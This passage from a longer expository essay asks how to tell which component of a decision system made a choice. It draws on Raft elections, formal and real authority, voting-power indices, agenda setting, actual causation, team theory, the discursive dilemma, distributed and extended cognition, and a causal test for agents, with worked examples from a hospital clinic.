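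Shifting command also makes it harder to establish afterwards who was in charge. If a patient dies after leadership has changed four times in ten minutes, the people in the room may disagree about who was leading when someone gave a particular drug. The problem is greater in the reticular model, where no identifiable act gives a module command. One module's confident figure spreads to its partners and comes back to it, and by the time ten modules agree, each module's figure combines figures from many modules.

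### One leader per term

Computer engineers face a similar problem when several servers keep copies of the same data. Any server should be able to take over if the leader fails, but two leaders sending different instructions could corrupt the data. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a method that solves this by allowing at most one leader in each numbered period, or term.

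The leader sends regular messages to the other servers. If a server receives none within a randomly chosen time, it starts a new term, votes for itself and requests votes from the others. Each server can vote only once per term, and a candidate needs a majority of all the servers. In a group of five this means three votes, and since any two sets of three must share a server, two candidates cannot both win in the same term. If the votes split and no candidate wins, the term has no leader. The servers then try again after new random waits, which make another tie unlikely.

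Each server in Raft keeps a log of the instructions it has received and does not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Knowledge is therefore necessary for authority but not sufficient. A server with an up-to-date log has no power until it wins a majority of votes, and a leader normally stays in place until it fails or loses contact, even if another server could do the job better.

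Raft gives up some of the speed and flexibility that McCulloch admired. The servers can't accept new instructions during an election, and they can't elect a leader if a majority are unreachable. The arrangement also suits servers better than ships, because servers only need to agree on the order of instructions, not judge whether they are wise.

A leader cut off by a network fault may keep issuing instructions after the other servers have replaced it. These have no lasting effect, because an instruction becomes final only once a majority of the servers have stored it. The old leader steps down when it receives a message with a higher term number. Unlike trauma teams and brainstems, the servers number each leader's term and record that number with every log entry the leader creates, so an engineer who knows which server won each election can work out which one issued any instruction.

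## How can one tell which component made the choice?

Like Raft's servers, hospitals and companies keep records. Their records usually show who signed an order, but the signer may only have formalized a choice that other people and machines had already made.

Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have developed several tests that can help identify who made a choice, beyond checking who signed off on it. Five are especially useful: formal authority, real authority, voting power, agenda control and actual causation. Most of their inventors were asking narrower questions, and the tests often give different results for the same choice.

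### Formal authority

The test of formal authority identifies the decision maker as whoever had the recognised right to make the choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) traces this right to several sources, including ownership, contracts, company charters, custom and law. The right can be limited to certain matters. A company's shareholders, for example, elect the directors and vote on mergers, while the directors have wide powers over most other business.

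An observer can often apply this test by looking up a document, and the answer is clear even when the reasons for the choice are not. If Stanley Tools had given its vice-president the right to choose the site of its European headquarters, then he chose Geneva, whether he did it for the company or for his children.

The test misleads when the person with the right to decide approves whatever they are given. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and that those executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. Similarly, external members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

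The right to choose can also come in degrees. A superior may let a subordinate act without asking, but keep the power to stop him at some loss to herself. If stopping a project means a loss of 10 for her, she will put up with any project whose faults mean a smaller loss. A legislature that can remove a president only by impeachment likewise tolerates many decisions it dislikes.

### Real authority

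Real authority is effective control over which option is taken, and Aghion and Tirole explain how someone without the right to choose can have it. In their model, a superior employs a subordinate to investigate several projects that at first look alike to both. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e.

If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. His favourite may not be hers, but on average it is worth something to her, whereas a project picked blindly could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

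Suppose, with invented figures, that the superior is informed with probability 0.3 and the subordinate, independently, with probability 0.8.

| Who effectively decides | Formula | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | E | 0.30 |
| Subordinate | (1 − E)e | 0.56 |
| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.14 |

The superior has the right to decide in every case, yet the subordinate effectively decides nearly twice as often as she does. If she gave him that right, he would decide in 80% of cases and she in 6%. The difference comes from the 24% of cases in which both are informed, because only then does the right to overrule matter.

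These figures keep each party's knowledge fixed, but in the model that knowledge depends partly on who holds the right to decide. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, and his superior has less, so giving him formal authority also tends to make him better informed. Even if his superior keeps that right, he gains real authority when she has too many subordinates to supervise or too little time before a decision is due.

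A superior who cannot tell the projects apart can still use her formal authority to limit the choice. Suppose she knows that one of the projects would lose her money, but not which one. She can rule it out by withholding approval until the subordinate proves that his proposal is a different one.

This test is harder to apply to a single choice than to a long run of them, because an informed superior who agrees with a proposal and an uninformed one who gives in to it both record the same approval. Suppose the two people above prefer the same project 60 per cent of the time. The superior then approves the subordinate's proposal in 0.56 + 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.704 of all cases. About a fifth of those approvals are her own informed choices, but the paperwork does not show which.

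The test is also doubtful when a component supplies information but proposes nothing. A nurse who gives a medicine whenever a thermometer shows more than 39 degrees relies entirely on the thermometer's information. It would be odd to say that the thermometer decided, since somebody else chose the limit and what to do above it. It is more natural to say that the subordinate in the model decided, because he has a favourite project and recommends it.

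### Voting power

When a decision system combines its members' judgments by a vote, the voting-power test measures how much each member can affect the result. The American lawyer John Banzhaf developed the best-known measure in the 1960s. It is based on the principle that a member's power comes from the ability to change the outcome, as UNC's *Banzhaf Power Index* explains.

Suppose a committee has three members, A with two votes and B and C with one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. It can pass with the support of A and B, A and C, or all three. A member is pivotal in one of these groups if the proposal would fail without that member. A is pivotal in all three groups, B only in the group of A and B, and C only in the group of A and C. That makes five pivotal positions, so A has 3/5 of the power, and B and C have 1/5 each.

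A has only half the votes but more than half the power, because nothing can pass without A. The mismatch can be larger, as in a Moravian University example from Scottish politics, where the Liberal Democrats had 14 more seats than the Greens but the same share of the power, 3/27. Banzhaf used his index to argue that weighted voting on a county board in New York was unfair, and he applied similar mathematics to the US Electoral College in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*.

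The main alternative, the Shapley-Shubik index, is based on members joining in support of a proposal one at a time. Cut the Knot's *Weighted Voting and Power Indices* explains that a member's power is the share of all possible orders in which that member's votes complete the majority. For the committee above, A completes it in four of the six orders and B and C in one each, so A's share is 2/3 instead of 3/5. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* describes the two indices as comparable but not equivalent. Both calculations are correct, so an observer who wants a single figure for A's power has to choose between them.

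Banzhaf's index also gives every combination of votes equal weight, as if each member tossed a coin. Real voters lean one way or another, and this can greatly change the chance of being pivotal. In a simple majority vote, a voter is pivotal when the others split evenly. If 100 others each toss a coin, this happens about 8 per cent of the time. If each independently favours the proposal with probability 0.6, it happens only about 1 per cent of the time. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* raises objections of this kind.

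A member's power under the rules may also be a poor measure of their role in a particular vote. When A, B and C all support a proposal, only A is pivotal. When C opposes it and the others support it, A and B are both pivotal, even though A has three times B's power on Banzhaf's index.

### Agenda control

A voting index also leaves out whoever wrote the proposal. The decision maker under the test of agenda control is the component that determined which options the others could choose from.

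*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies public bodies that submit a budget to the voters. The official who writes the proposal, called the setter, wants to spend as much as possible. The voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law.

In an invented example, the setter wants to spend 100 and the deciding voter wants 50. The voter dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50, and accepts any proposal at least as good as the fallback. If the fallback is 20, the voter will accept anything from 20 to 80, since both are 30 away from 50. The setter therefore proposes 80.

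| Fallback if the voter says no | Highest budget the voter will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |

If rival officials could make counter-proposals, competition would bring the result to 50 whatever the fallback was. A setter without rivals gains more as the fallback gets worse for the voter, but gains nothing once the fallback reaches 50, because no majority would approve a higher budget. At a fallback of 70, the voter would welcome a cut, but the setter never offers one. At a fallback of 20, the voter has all the voting power, yet ends up no better off than if spending had stayed at 20.

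The fallback can even determine which voter matters. Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that wants three voters to approve an expensive replacement for a bridge. The better the old bridge is, the less the department can persuade a majority to spend. In their example, as the old bridge improves, the voter whose limit restrains the department changes from voter 2 to voter 1, then to 3, back to 2 and finally to 1 again, although none of the voters' views change.

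A setter may have even more control when it can make a series of proposals. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a setter who adapts each proposal to the policy that earlier votes put in place. Although the voters look ahead and the setter cannot promise what it will propose later, it gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the original fallback was. This result requires a rich set of possible policies, as when a legislature divides a sum of money among many recipients. It does not hold for the single budget above, because a voter who wants 50 will never agree to move from 80 to 100.

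The test can overstate the setter's influence, because somebody else may have chosen the fallback. In Oregon, a school district could raise a certain amount without asking the voters. This amount was a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year since then. A base of $1,000 would have grown to about $37,000 by 1978, while a district with no base had to ask the voters for everything. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with small bases would spend more, other things being equal, and were still preparing to test this. If they were right, the people who set school spending in 1916 still had some influence over it sixty years later.

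*The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) stresses that an analyst can predict a result only after specifying what the setters and voters want, the rules of the procedure, whether voters look ahead, and what everyone knows. A setter who misjudges the voters may lose the vote, and one who wants 50 gains nothing from controlling the agenda. Leaving out an option that nobody would have chosen doesn't affect the choice either, unless its presence would have provided useful information, as the snails did for the diner.

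### Actual causation

A component may have helped make a choice even if the choice would have been the same without it. In an 11–0 election, any one voter could have switched sides without changing the winner. If a vote counts as a cause only when the result would have been different without it, which seems natural, then nobody's vote caused the victory.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that avoids this result. The analyst first describes the situation with variables and equations. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses the example of a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes the forest, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, F = min(L, M). To find what would have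 happened without the match, the analyst sets M to 0 and recalculates F.

Roughly, A is a cause of B if both occurred and B depends on A in some setting of the other variables. B must also still occur in that setting if A is left as it was, and further conditions exclude irrelevant details. For any voter in the 11–0 election, suppose five of the others had supported the loser. The vote would have been 6–5, and that voter could have reversed it by switching sides. Every vote for the winner was therefore a cause of the victory.

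Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a scale. If N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on a component, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

A component that was not a cause scores 0. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result alone. In an 11–0 election, five others must switch before one voter could reverse the result, so each voter scores 1/6. When A, B and C in the committee above all support a proposal, A scores 1, while B and C each score 1/2. These scores describe what happened on one occasion, whereas Banzhaf's shares average over every possible combination of votes.

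Engineers can use the same scale to look for weak points. If a system's output depends on one component, that component scores 1 and its failure would stop the system. If three components can each do the job alone, each scores 1/3, and the system survives the loss of any two. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) discusses the measure in connection with formal verification, the use of mathematics to check that a design meets its specification.

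The scores depend on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that records only who threw, both throws are causes and each gets a score of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause, and Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's a score of 1, or 1/2 if the analyst refuses to consider cases in which Billy misses. Halpern accepts that there is not necessarily a "right" model. He regards this as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which description of the world is better.

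Some contributions also get the same score when they seem to deserve different ones. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election all score 1. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They give each person a score of 1/2 and suggest weighting the contributions by size. By their own definition, however, each should score 1, since the porch would have held either load alone. Their weighted formula also gives both people 1, because removing either load would prevent the collapse without any other change.

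None of these scores depends on what anybody knew. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the score a person could have expected beforehand, given their beliefs. In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman who fired it has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Moral and legal blame depend on more than this number.

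Under the causal test, too many people count as decision makers. The patient who came to the clinic and the electrician who kept its computers running both helped cause the treatment. An observer needs another reason to exclude them, such as that neither chose between treatments.

### When each of several causes is enough

A result is overdetermined when more than one of its causes would have been enough alone. Gaines gives an example from research on how people judge distance. One experimenter removes every visual cue except cue A. People still judge distances accurately, so the experimenter concludes that A is the main cue. A rival removes every cue except B, gets equally good results, and concludes that B is the main cue.

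Both experiments are sound, but neither supports its conclusion. Each cue is enough for an accurate judgment, and people use whichever is available without noticing that they have switched. Keeping only one cue therefore makes that cue look important, whichever one it is. Removing one cue at a time would be just as misleading, because judgments would stay accurate each time and neither cue would seem to matter. In Halpern's notation, accurate judgment is max(A, B), and each cue scores 1/2.

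People who study organisations can make the same mistake. If the staff and the software usually agree, a manager can seem to show that the staff make the decisions by switching off the software for a week and finding that the decisions stay the same. The software's supplier can seem to show that the software makes them by having the staff approve every recommendation for a week, which also leaves the decisions unchanged.

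It is more informative to make the components disagree and see which one prevails. Gaines notes that optical illusions can arise when cues to distance conflict, and a researcher can use such an illusion to find out which cue people follow. Researchers can do something similar with a person and a machine by making the machine give a wrong answer and measuring how often the person accepts it. But this shows only which component prevails when they conflict, not that the same component was responsible every time they agreed.

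### The five tests in the clinic

The clinic's patient can now go through all five tests. Earlier, changing any one of the four parts of the decision would have reversed the result, but this time the clinic has a more detailed procedure.

A vendor designed the screen, which lets the doctor either treat the patient or send the patient home. It leaves out a quick test because no hospital had asked for one. A committee wrote the protocol, under which a doctor's order to treat takes effect only if the machine's probability of infection is above 0.10 or the patient meets a checklist of symptoms. The screen shows a green light if either condition is met. In this case both are, since the machine reports 0.15 and the patient meets the checklist. The doctor has a full waiting room and no view of her own about the patient, and she signs the order because she signs whenever she sees a green light. She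 would have ordered the quick test if the screen had offered it.

| Test | Vendor | Checklist | Machine | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | No | No | No | Yes |
| Real authority | No | Shared | Shared | No |
| Banzhaf share | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Agenda control | Yes | No | No | No |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The doctor has formal authority because the order needs her signature and she is free to refuse it. She should have refused, given the values in the original clinic table, but she never did the calculation. Under the test, the choice is therefore hers, even though she would have rejected it if she had thought about it.

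Her signature depended only on the light, so the information that governed the choice came from the machine and the checklist. They had real authority only in a loose sense. Like the thermometer, neither had a preference, and the committee had already decided what would follow from their results.

The protocol works like the committee with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3. Nothing happens without the doctor, and she needs the support of at least one of the two checks, so she has 3/5 of the voting power. That share describes what the rules let her do, because Banzhaf's calculation counts combinations in which she disagrees with the checks, which this doctor never does in practice.

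The vendor controlled the agenda and left out the quick test, which was the best option on the earlier figures. Unlike the setter in the budget example, the vendor had no preferred result and may not have known that it was limiting anyone's choice.

For the causal test, let D be 1 if the doctor signs, M be 1 if the machine's figure is above the cut-off, and C be 1 if the patient meets the checklist. Then

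treated = min(D, max(M, C))

The doctor scores 1 because there would have been no treatment without her signature. If the machine had reported 0.05, the checklist would still have turned the light green. The machine's report makes a difference only if one other thing also changes, so the machine scores 1/2. The checklist scores 1/2 for the same reason. The vendor appears in the calculation only if the analyst adds a variable for whether the screen offered the quick test. The vendor then scores 1, because the doctor would have ordered the test instead of treating the patient at once.

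The committee never ranks first, although its cut-off and checklist contain the only judgments about how bad a missed infection is compared with needless treatment. Raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.18 would have changed nothing for this patient, because the checklist would still have allowed treatment. But the committee's score depends on whether the analyst treats the protocol as one variable or several. If the whole protocol is one variable, a single change to it could have prevented the treatment, and the committee scores 1.

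A small change in the story can change one answer without changing the others. If the doctor had examined the patient carefully and decided on treatment for good reasons of her own, she would have had real authority. The signature, the voting weights, the vendor's menu and the hospital's records would all be the same as they are now.

### Several questions or no fact of the matter

The disagreement may arise because "who made the choice?" covers several questions with different answers. A visitor who needs to know whose consent the clinic requires is asking about formal authority. A manager who wants to prevent needless treatment is asking what would change the result. Either adding the quick test to the screen or persuading the doctor to think before she signs would work, but raising the cut-off alone would not. These answers don't conflict, just as a book's author, publisher and owner can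 be three different people.

This explains most of the disagreement in the table, but not the cases in which a single test fails to pick out one component. The machine and the checklist are equal on all five tests, so the question of which one allowed the treatment may have no answer.

A question can have an answer even when nobody knows it. The records may not show whether the doctor examined the patient, but she either did or did not. A slow-motion film would show whose rock broke the bottle. More evidence can settle such cases, and a model that includes that evidence is better than one that leaves it out.

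More evidence about the clinic's software could also break the tie between the machine and the checklist. A program that tests whether either of two conditions is true typically checks one first and skips the other if the first is true. If the software checks the machine's figure first, the machine turned on the light and the checklist did nothing, like Billy's rock. A programmer could reverse this by swapping the two conditions in the code, with no effect on any patient. The detailed model gives a definite answer, but few people who asked who chose the treatment would care about it.

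Gaines points out that "optimum" can mean a solution that no other solution beats, or one that beats all the others. If two solutions tie for first place, both are optimal in the first sense but neither is in the second. The word "decider" is ambiguous in the same way. In the clinic, the doctor and the vendor both scored 1 for degree of responsibility, so nobody had more responsibility than the doctor, but she did not have more than everyone else. An observer can therefore correctly call her a decider, but not the decider.

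Some answers are better than others even when no single component made the choice. Once researchers on distance perception accepted that there were several cues, they stopped arguing about which was the main one and studied how each worked. An investigator can likewise establish that the doctor could have refused, that she didn't look at the evidence, that either check would have been enough, and that a better option was missing. These facts hold even if people can't agree on whose choice it was.

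An organisation that needs to name one decision maker can also choose that person or component in advance. Raft does this by requiring a majority vote for each leader, and a hospital does it by requiring a doctor's signature. Such a rule makes it easier to direct questions and complaints, but it does not give the doctor any more information about the patient, such as a missing test result. A hospital that treats her signature as evidence that she weighed the options confuses formal authority with real authority.

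All five tests can only identify decision makers among the clinic's components, so they cannot show that the clinic itself decided, which is the answer many patients would give first.

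## Can the decision maker be the whole system?

A patient who says "the clinic decided" is treating the clinic as a single decision maker, although its doctor, software and committee each supplied only part of the choice. Most decision theorists would hesitate to agree. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) observe that the field almost universally presupposes that agency belongs to individuals, each acting on her own preferences and beliefs, even when those preferences are altruistic. A small body of work instead allows teams to count as agents. Arguments for the patient's view also come from law, anthropology, the philosophy of mind and computer science, but they don't all support the same claim.

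### Teams with one aim

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams from the 1950s. Members of a team share one aim but have different information and control different actions. Groves notes that such a team has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. In Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, a team problem has two or more decisions, and each can depend on different information. The central task is to find the best rules for gathering the information and acting on it. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics places the theory between individual decision theory and game theory.

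Suppose a nurse and a laboratory technician can each order treatment for the clinic's patient on their own, but cannot talk to each other. Both accept the values in the original clinic table and a 0.15 probability of infection. The nurse sees whether the patient has a fever, and the technician sees whether the patient's blood is abnormal. Each sign appears in 80 per cent of ill patients and 30 per cent of well ones, and the two signs are independent among ill patients and among well ones.

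For a patient with abnormal blood, the probability of infection rises to

0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.3) = 0.32

This is well above the treatment threshold of 0.18, so if the nurse never orders treatment, the technician should order it for every patient with abnormal blood.

But suppose the nurse orders treatment for everyone with a fever. The technician's order then makes a difference only when the patient has no fever. Among patients with abnormal blood and no fever, the probability of infection is

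(0.15 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.15 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.12

This is below the threshold, so the technician should never order treatment. The technician's information and values are the same in both cases, and only the nurse's rule has changed.

| Expected utility | Nurse never orders | Nurse orders if there is a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Technician never orders | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Technician orders if blood is abnormal | 90.7 | 89.3 |

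If each acts on the sign in front of them, as each would when working alone, they treat too many well patients. If each leaves treatment to the other, nobody gets treated. Neither can work out the best rule without knowing the other's, so the two rules have to be chosen together. Members who ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" can rule out the two worse pairs of rules, but the two best are equally good, so they still need a convention or an instruction to choose between them.

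Reassigning control can do more. If treatment required an order from both of them, and each gave the order when they saw their own sign, the expected utility would be 92.1, which is the most that one person who saw both results could achieve.

Team theory therefore gives a precise reason to treat several people's choices as one problem, but it does not show that the team solves the problem. A manager could calculate the rules and hand them out, in which case the manager looks like the decision maker. The theory also assumes that the members share the same values, and disagreement about values is what made the original clinic hard to analyse. If the nurse gave more weight than the technician to a week of worry, they would be players in a game rather than a team in the theory's sense.

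### The discursive dilemma

A group with no manager can still reach a conclusion that its members did not reach. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) uses an example from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
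|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is therefore not liable if the court votes directly on liability, but is liable if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for what it does.

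They prove that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns members' judgments into group judgments on at least two propositions, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction. It sets three conditions. Universal domain requires the procedure to work for every combination of individual judgments, provided each member's own judgments are rational. Anonymity requires that it not matter which member holds which view. Systematicity requires that the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete (the group takes a position on every proposition), consistent (it never contradicts itself) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

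The proof for three people is short. In the table, "valid contract", "breach" and "not both" each have the support of two judges, so anonymity and systematicity force the court to treat them alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, because rejecting "not both" commits it to accepting both "valid contract" and "breach", which it has rejected.

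A group that wants to be rational therefore has to give something up. It can let one person's judgments stand for everyone's, which violates anonymity. It can vote only on certain premises and deduce the rest, which violates systematicity. Or it can require a larger majority and accept that some questions will go undecided. With three issues, requiring support from more than two thirds of the members guarantees consistency. But no proposition in the judges' table has that much support, so the court would reach no verdict.

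A group that deduces its conclusion from votes on the premises can make a decision that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose giving up the rise. But two of the three accept each premise, so the group will give up the rise if it votes on the premises.

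The same pressure builds up over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, the earlier votes limit which positions it can consistently take, whatever most members now want. The views of a group that keeps its judgments consistent are therefore not determined by what most members think on each issue. *Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) gives a fuller account of what makes a group an agent. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises it, a group can be an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, even if its members do not share beliefs or desires.

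The employees are a good case for attributing a choice to a group, since no employee would have made it. But their votes and the procedure together determine the result, and somebody chose the procedure. List and Pettit acknowledge that people may disagree about which propositions are premises. The court could equally take "valid contract" and "not liable" as settled and infer that there was no breach. Whoever chooses the premises after seeing how the judges lean controls the verdict, much as a setter controls a budget.

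Some ways of staying consistent leave the group with no view of its own. If one member has authority over all the judgments, the group's views are that member's. List also showed that majority judgments are consistent when an odd number of members can line up in a single order so that, for every proposition, all the supporters stand to one side of all the opponents. The group's judgments are then those of the member in the middle. The argument for a group agent is most convincing when the group settled its procedure in advance and the result matches no member's set of judgments.

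### Navigation on a naval ship

Unlike the judges and employees, who know the whole question, the members of many decision systems see only part of it. In November 1980 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam engines. He spent most of a day on the navigation bridge as the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle, and that day led to his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

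His main example is a ship he calls the *Palau*. Close to land, a team of up to ten people fixed its position, usually every three minutes. Two of them, the pelorus operators, stood on opposite sides of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, they sighted three landmarks through an instrument that showed each landmark's compass bearing. They reported the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who logged them and repeated them aloud. A plotter then drew them on a chart with a tool like a protractor.

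Each bearing places the ship on a line. If a lighthouse is due north, the ship lies on the north–south line through the lighthouse. If a tower is due east, the ship also lies on the east–west line through the tower, so it must be where the two lines cross. The third bearing is a check, because if its line misses the crossing, at least one of the bearings is wrong.

No individual carried out the whole computation from landmark to position. The operators took bearings, and the plotter, who had not sighted the landmarks, found where the lines crossed. The chart contained the work of surveyors who were not on board. Hutchins argues that such a team is a cognitive and computational system, with cognitive properties that differ from those of its members.

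The study convincingly explains how a computation can spread over people and tools, but it is weaker evidence that the system makes choices. Once the plotter has drawn the lines, at least one person knows the answer. By contrast, none of the three employees favoured giving up the rise. The navigation team's answer is also only a position, and somebody still has to choose a course. In the terms used for the clinic, the team settles what to believe about the state of the world, much as expert panels do for a decision centre, while other people may supply the options and values.

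### The extended mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998, proposing that a tool can be part of a single person's mind. According to Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, their hypothesis is that non-biological external resources can realise some mental states. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories.

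Clark gives three rough conditions for counting an object as part of a person's mind. The object must be reliably available and typically used, the person must endorse its information more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to get when needed. The clinic's green light meets all three for a doctor who signs whenever she sees it. It would fail the second for a more careful doctor who checked the machine's figure against her own examination. By these conditions, the light is most fully part of a doctor's mind when she exercises the least judgment, which makes the theory an awkward basis for crediting her with the choice. The theory also offers little support for treating the doctor and the committee as one mind, because Clark contrasts automatic endorsement with the way people usually treat each other's opinions.

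Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the hypothesis. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with their joke about why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark's answer in the joke is that the pencil was coupled to the mathematician. The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to assume that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but is not part of the muscle.

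So something else must separate thinking from other processes. Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking involves "nonderived content", meaning that does not come from social convention, as a stop sign's does. They add that brains process information differently from tools such as DVD players and cameras, which is why brains can recognise faces and use language and those devices cannot. They concede that cognitive psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They claim, as an empirical matter, that thinking happens to occur only inside the brain.

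Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that a single neuron does not think either, however well connected it is, yet nobody doubts that neurons are parts of something that does. For Clark, the question is whether the pencil belongs to a larger system that thinks, not whether the pencil itself thinks. He also argued that some thoughts have conventional content. People can reason by imagining overlapping circles, and only convention makes an overlap stand for the members that two sets have in common. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains the meaning of circles on paper, and that it is a separate question what gives a mental image its meaning.

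In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they agree that close coupling leaves something to explain. They hold that cognition spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly what it says and means. On that view, a clinic that investigates wrong green lights and corrects the protocol has a better claim to be one thinking system than a doctor with a light that nobody checks.

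Adams and Aizawa seem right that coupling alone is too weak a test, since it would count the electrician who keeps the clinic's computers running as part of the decision maker. But their objection concerns minds, and attributing a choice to an organisation need not credit it with a mind, just as saying that a court found a defendant liable does not imply that the court thinks.

### A causal test for agents

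One way to avoid the dispute about minds is to define an agent by how it would behave. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

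Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

An experimenter can now change the ice or the cheese and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

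| | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance if it heads left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese moved (p = 0.75, q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice changed (p = 0.25, q = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

A mouse that switches to the left in both new cases is an agent by this test. One that always goes right does just as well in the original case, but it fails the test because it does not adapt.

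The experiment can also show the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that varies one part of a system at a time, records which other parts respond, and labels some variables as decisions and others as goals. They prove that the labels are correct under stated assumptions, such as that agents always choose their best response.

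Under this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, a thermostat already built would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

The clinic is similar. Suppose a change in the drug raises the harm of treating a well patient from 20 to 60, and everyone hears about it. The treatment threshold rises to 1/(1 + 90/60) = 0.40. For a patient with a 0.15 probability of infection, treating now scores 0.15 × 90 + 0.85 × 40 = 47.5, against 85 for sending the patient home. Suppose also that the doctor still signs from habit. The software still compares 0.15 with its cut-off of 0.10, and the checklist still allows treatment. Together they go on treating, so by this test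 they do not form an agent. If the committee rewrites the protocol, the clinic with its committee has adapted and does count as an agent.

This gives "the clinic decided" a fairly exact meaning. The clinic that passes the test includes the committee and may take weeks to respond. The people and machines on duty the afternoon the patient arrives are applying a policy that would stay the same whatever effect the treatment had.

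### How the answer depends on the model

Whether the test finds an agent, and where, depends on which variables the observer includes, and more than one choice can be reasonable. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, producing the thermometer becomes the decision. If the observer leaves out correctness, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal.

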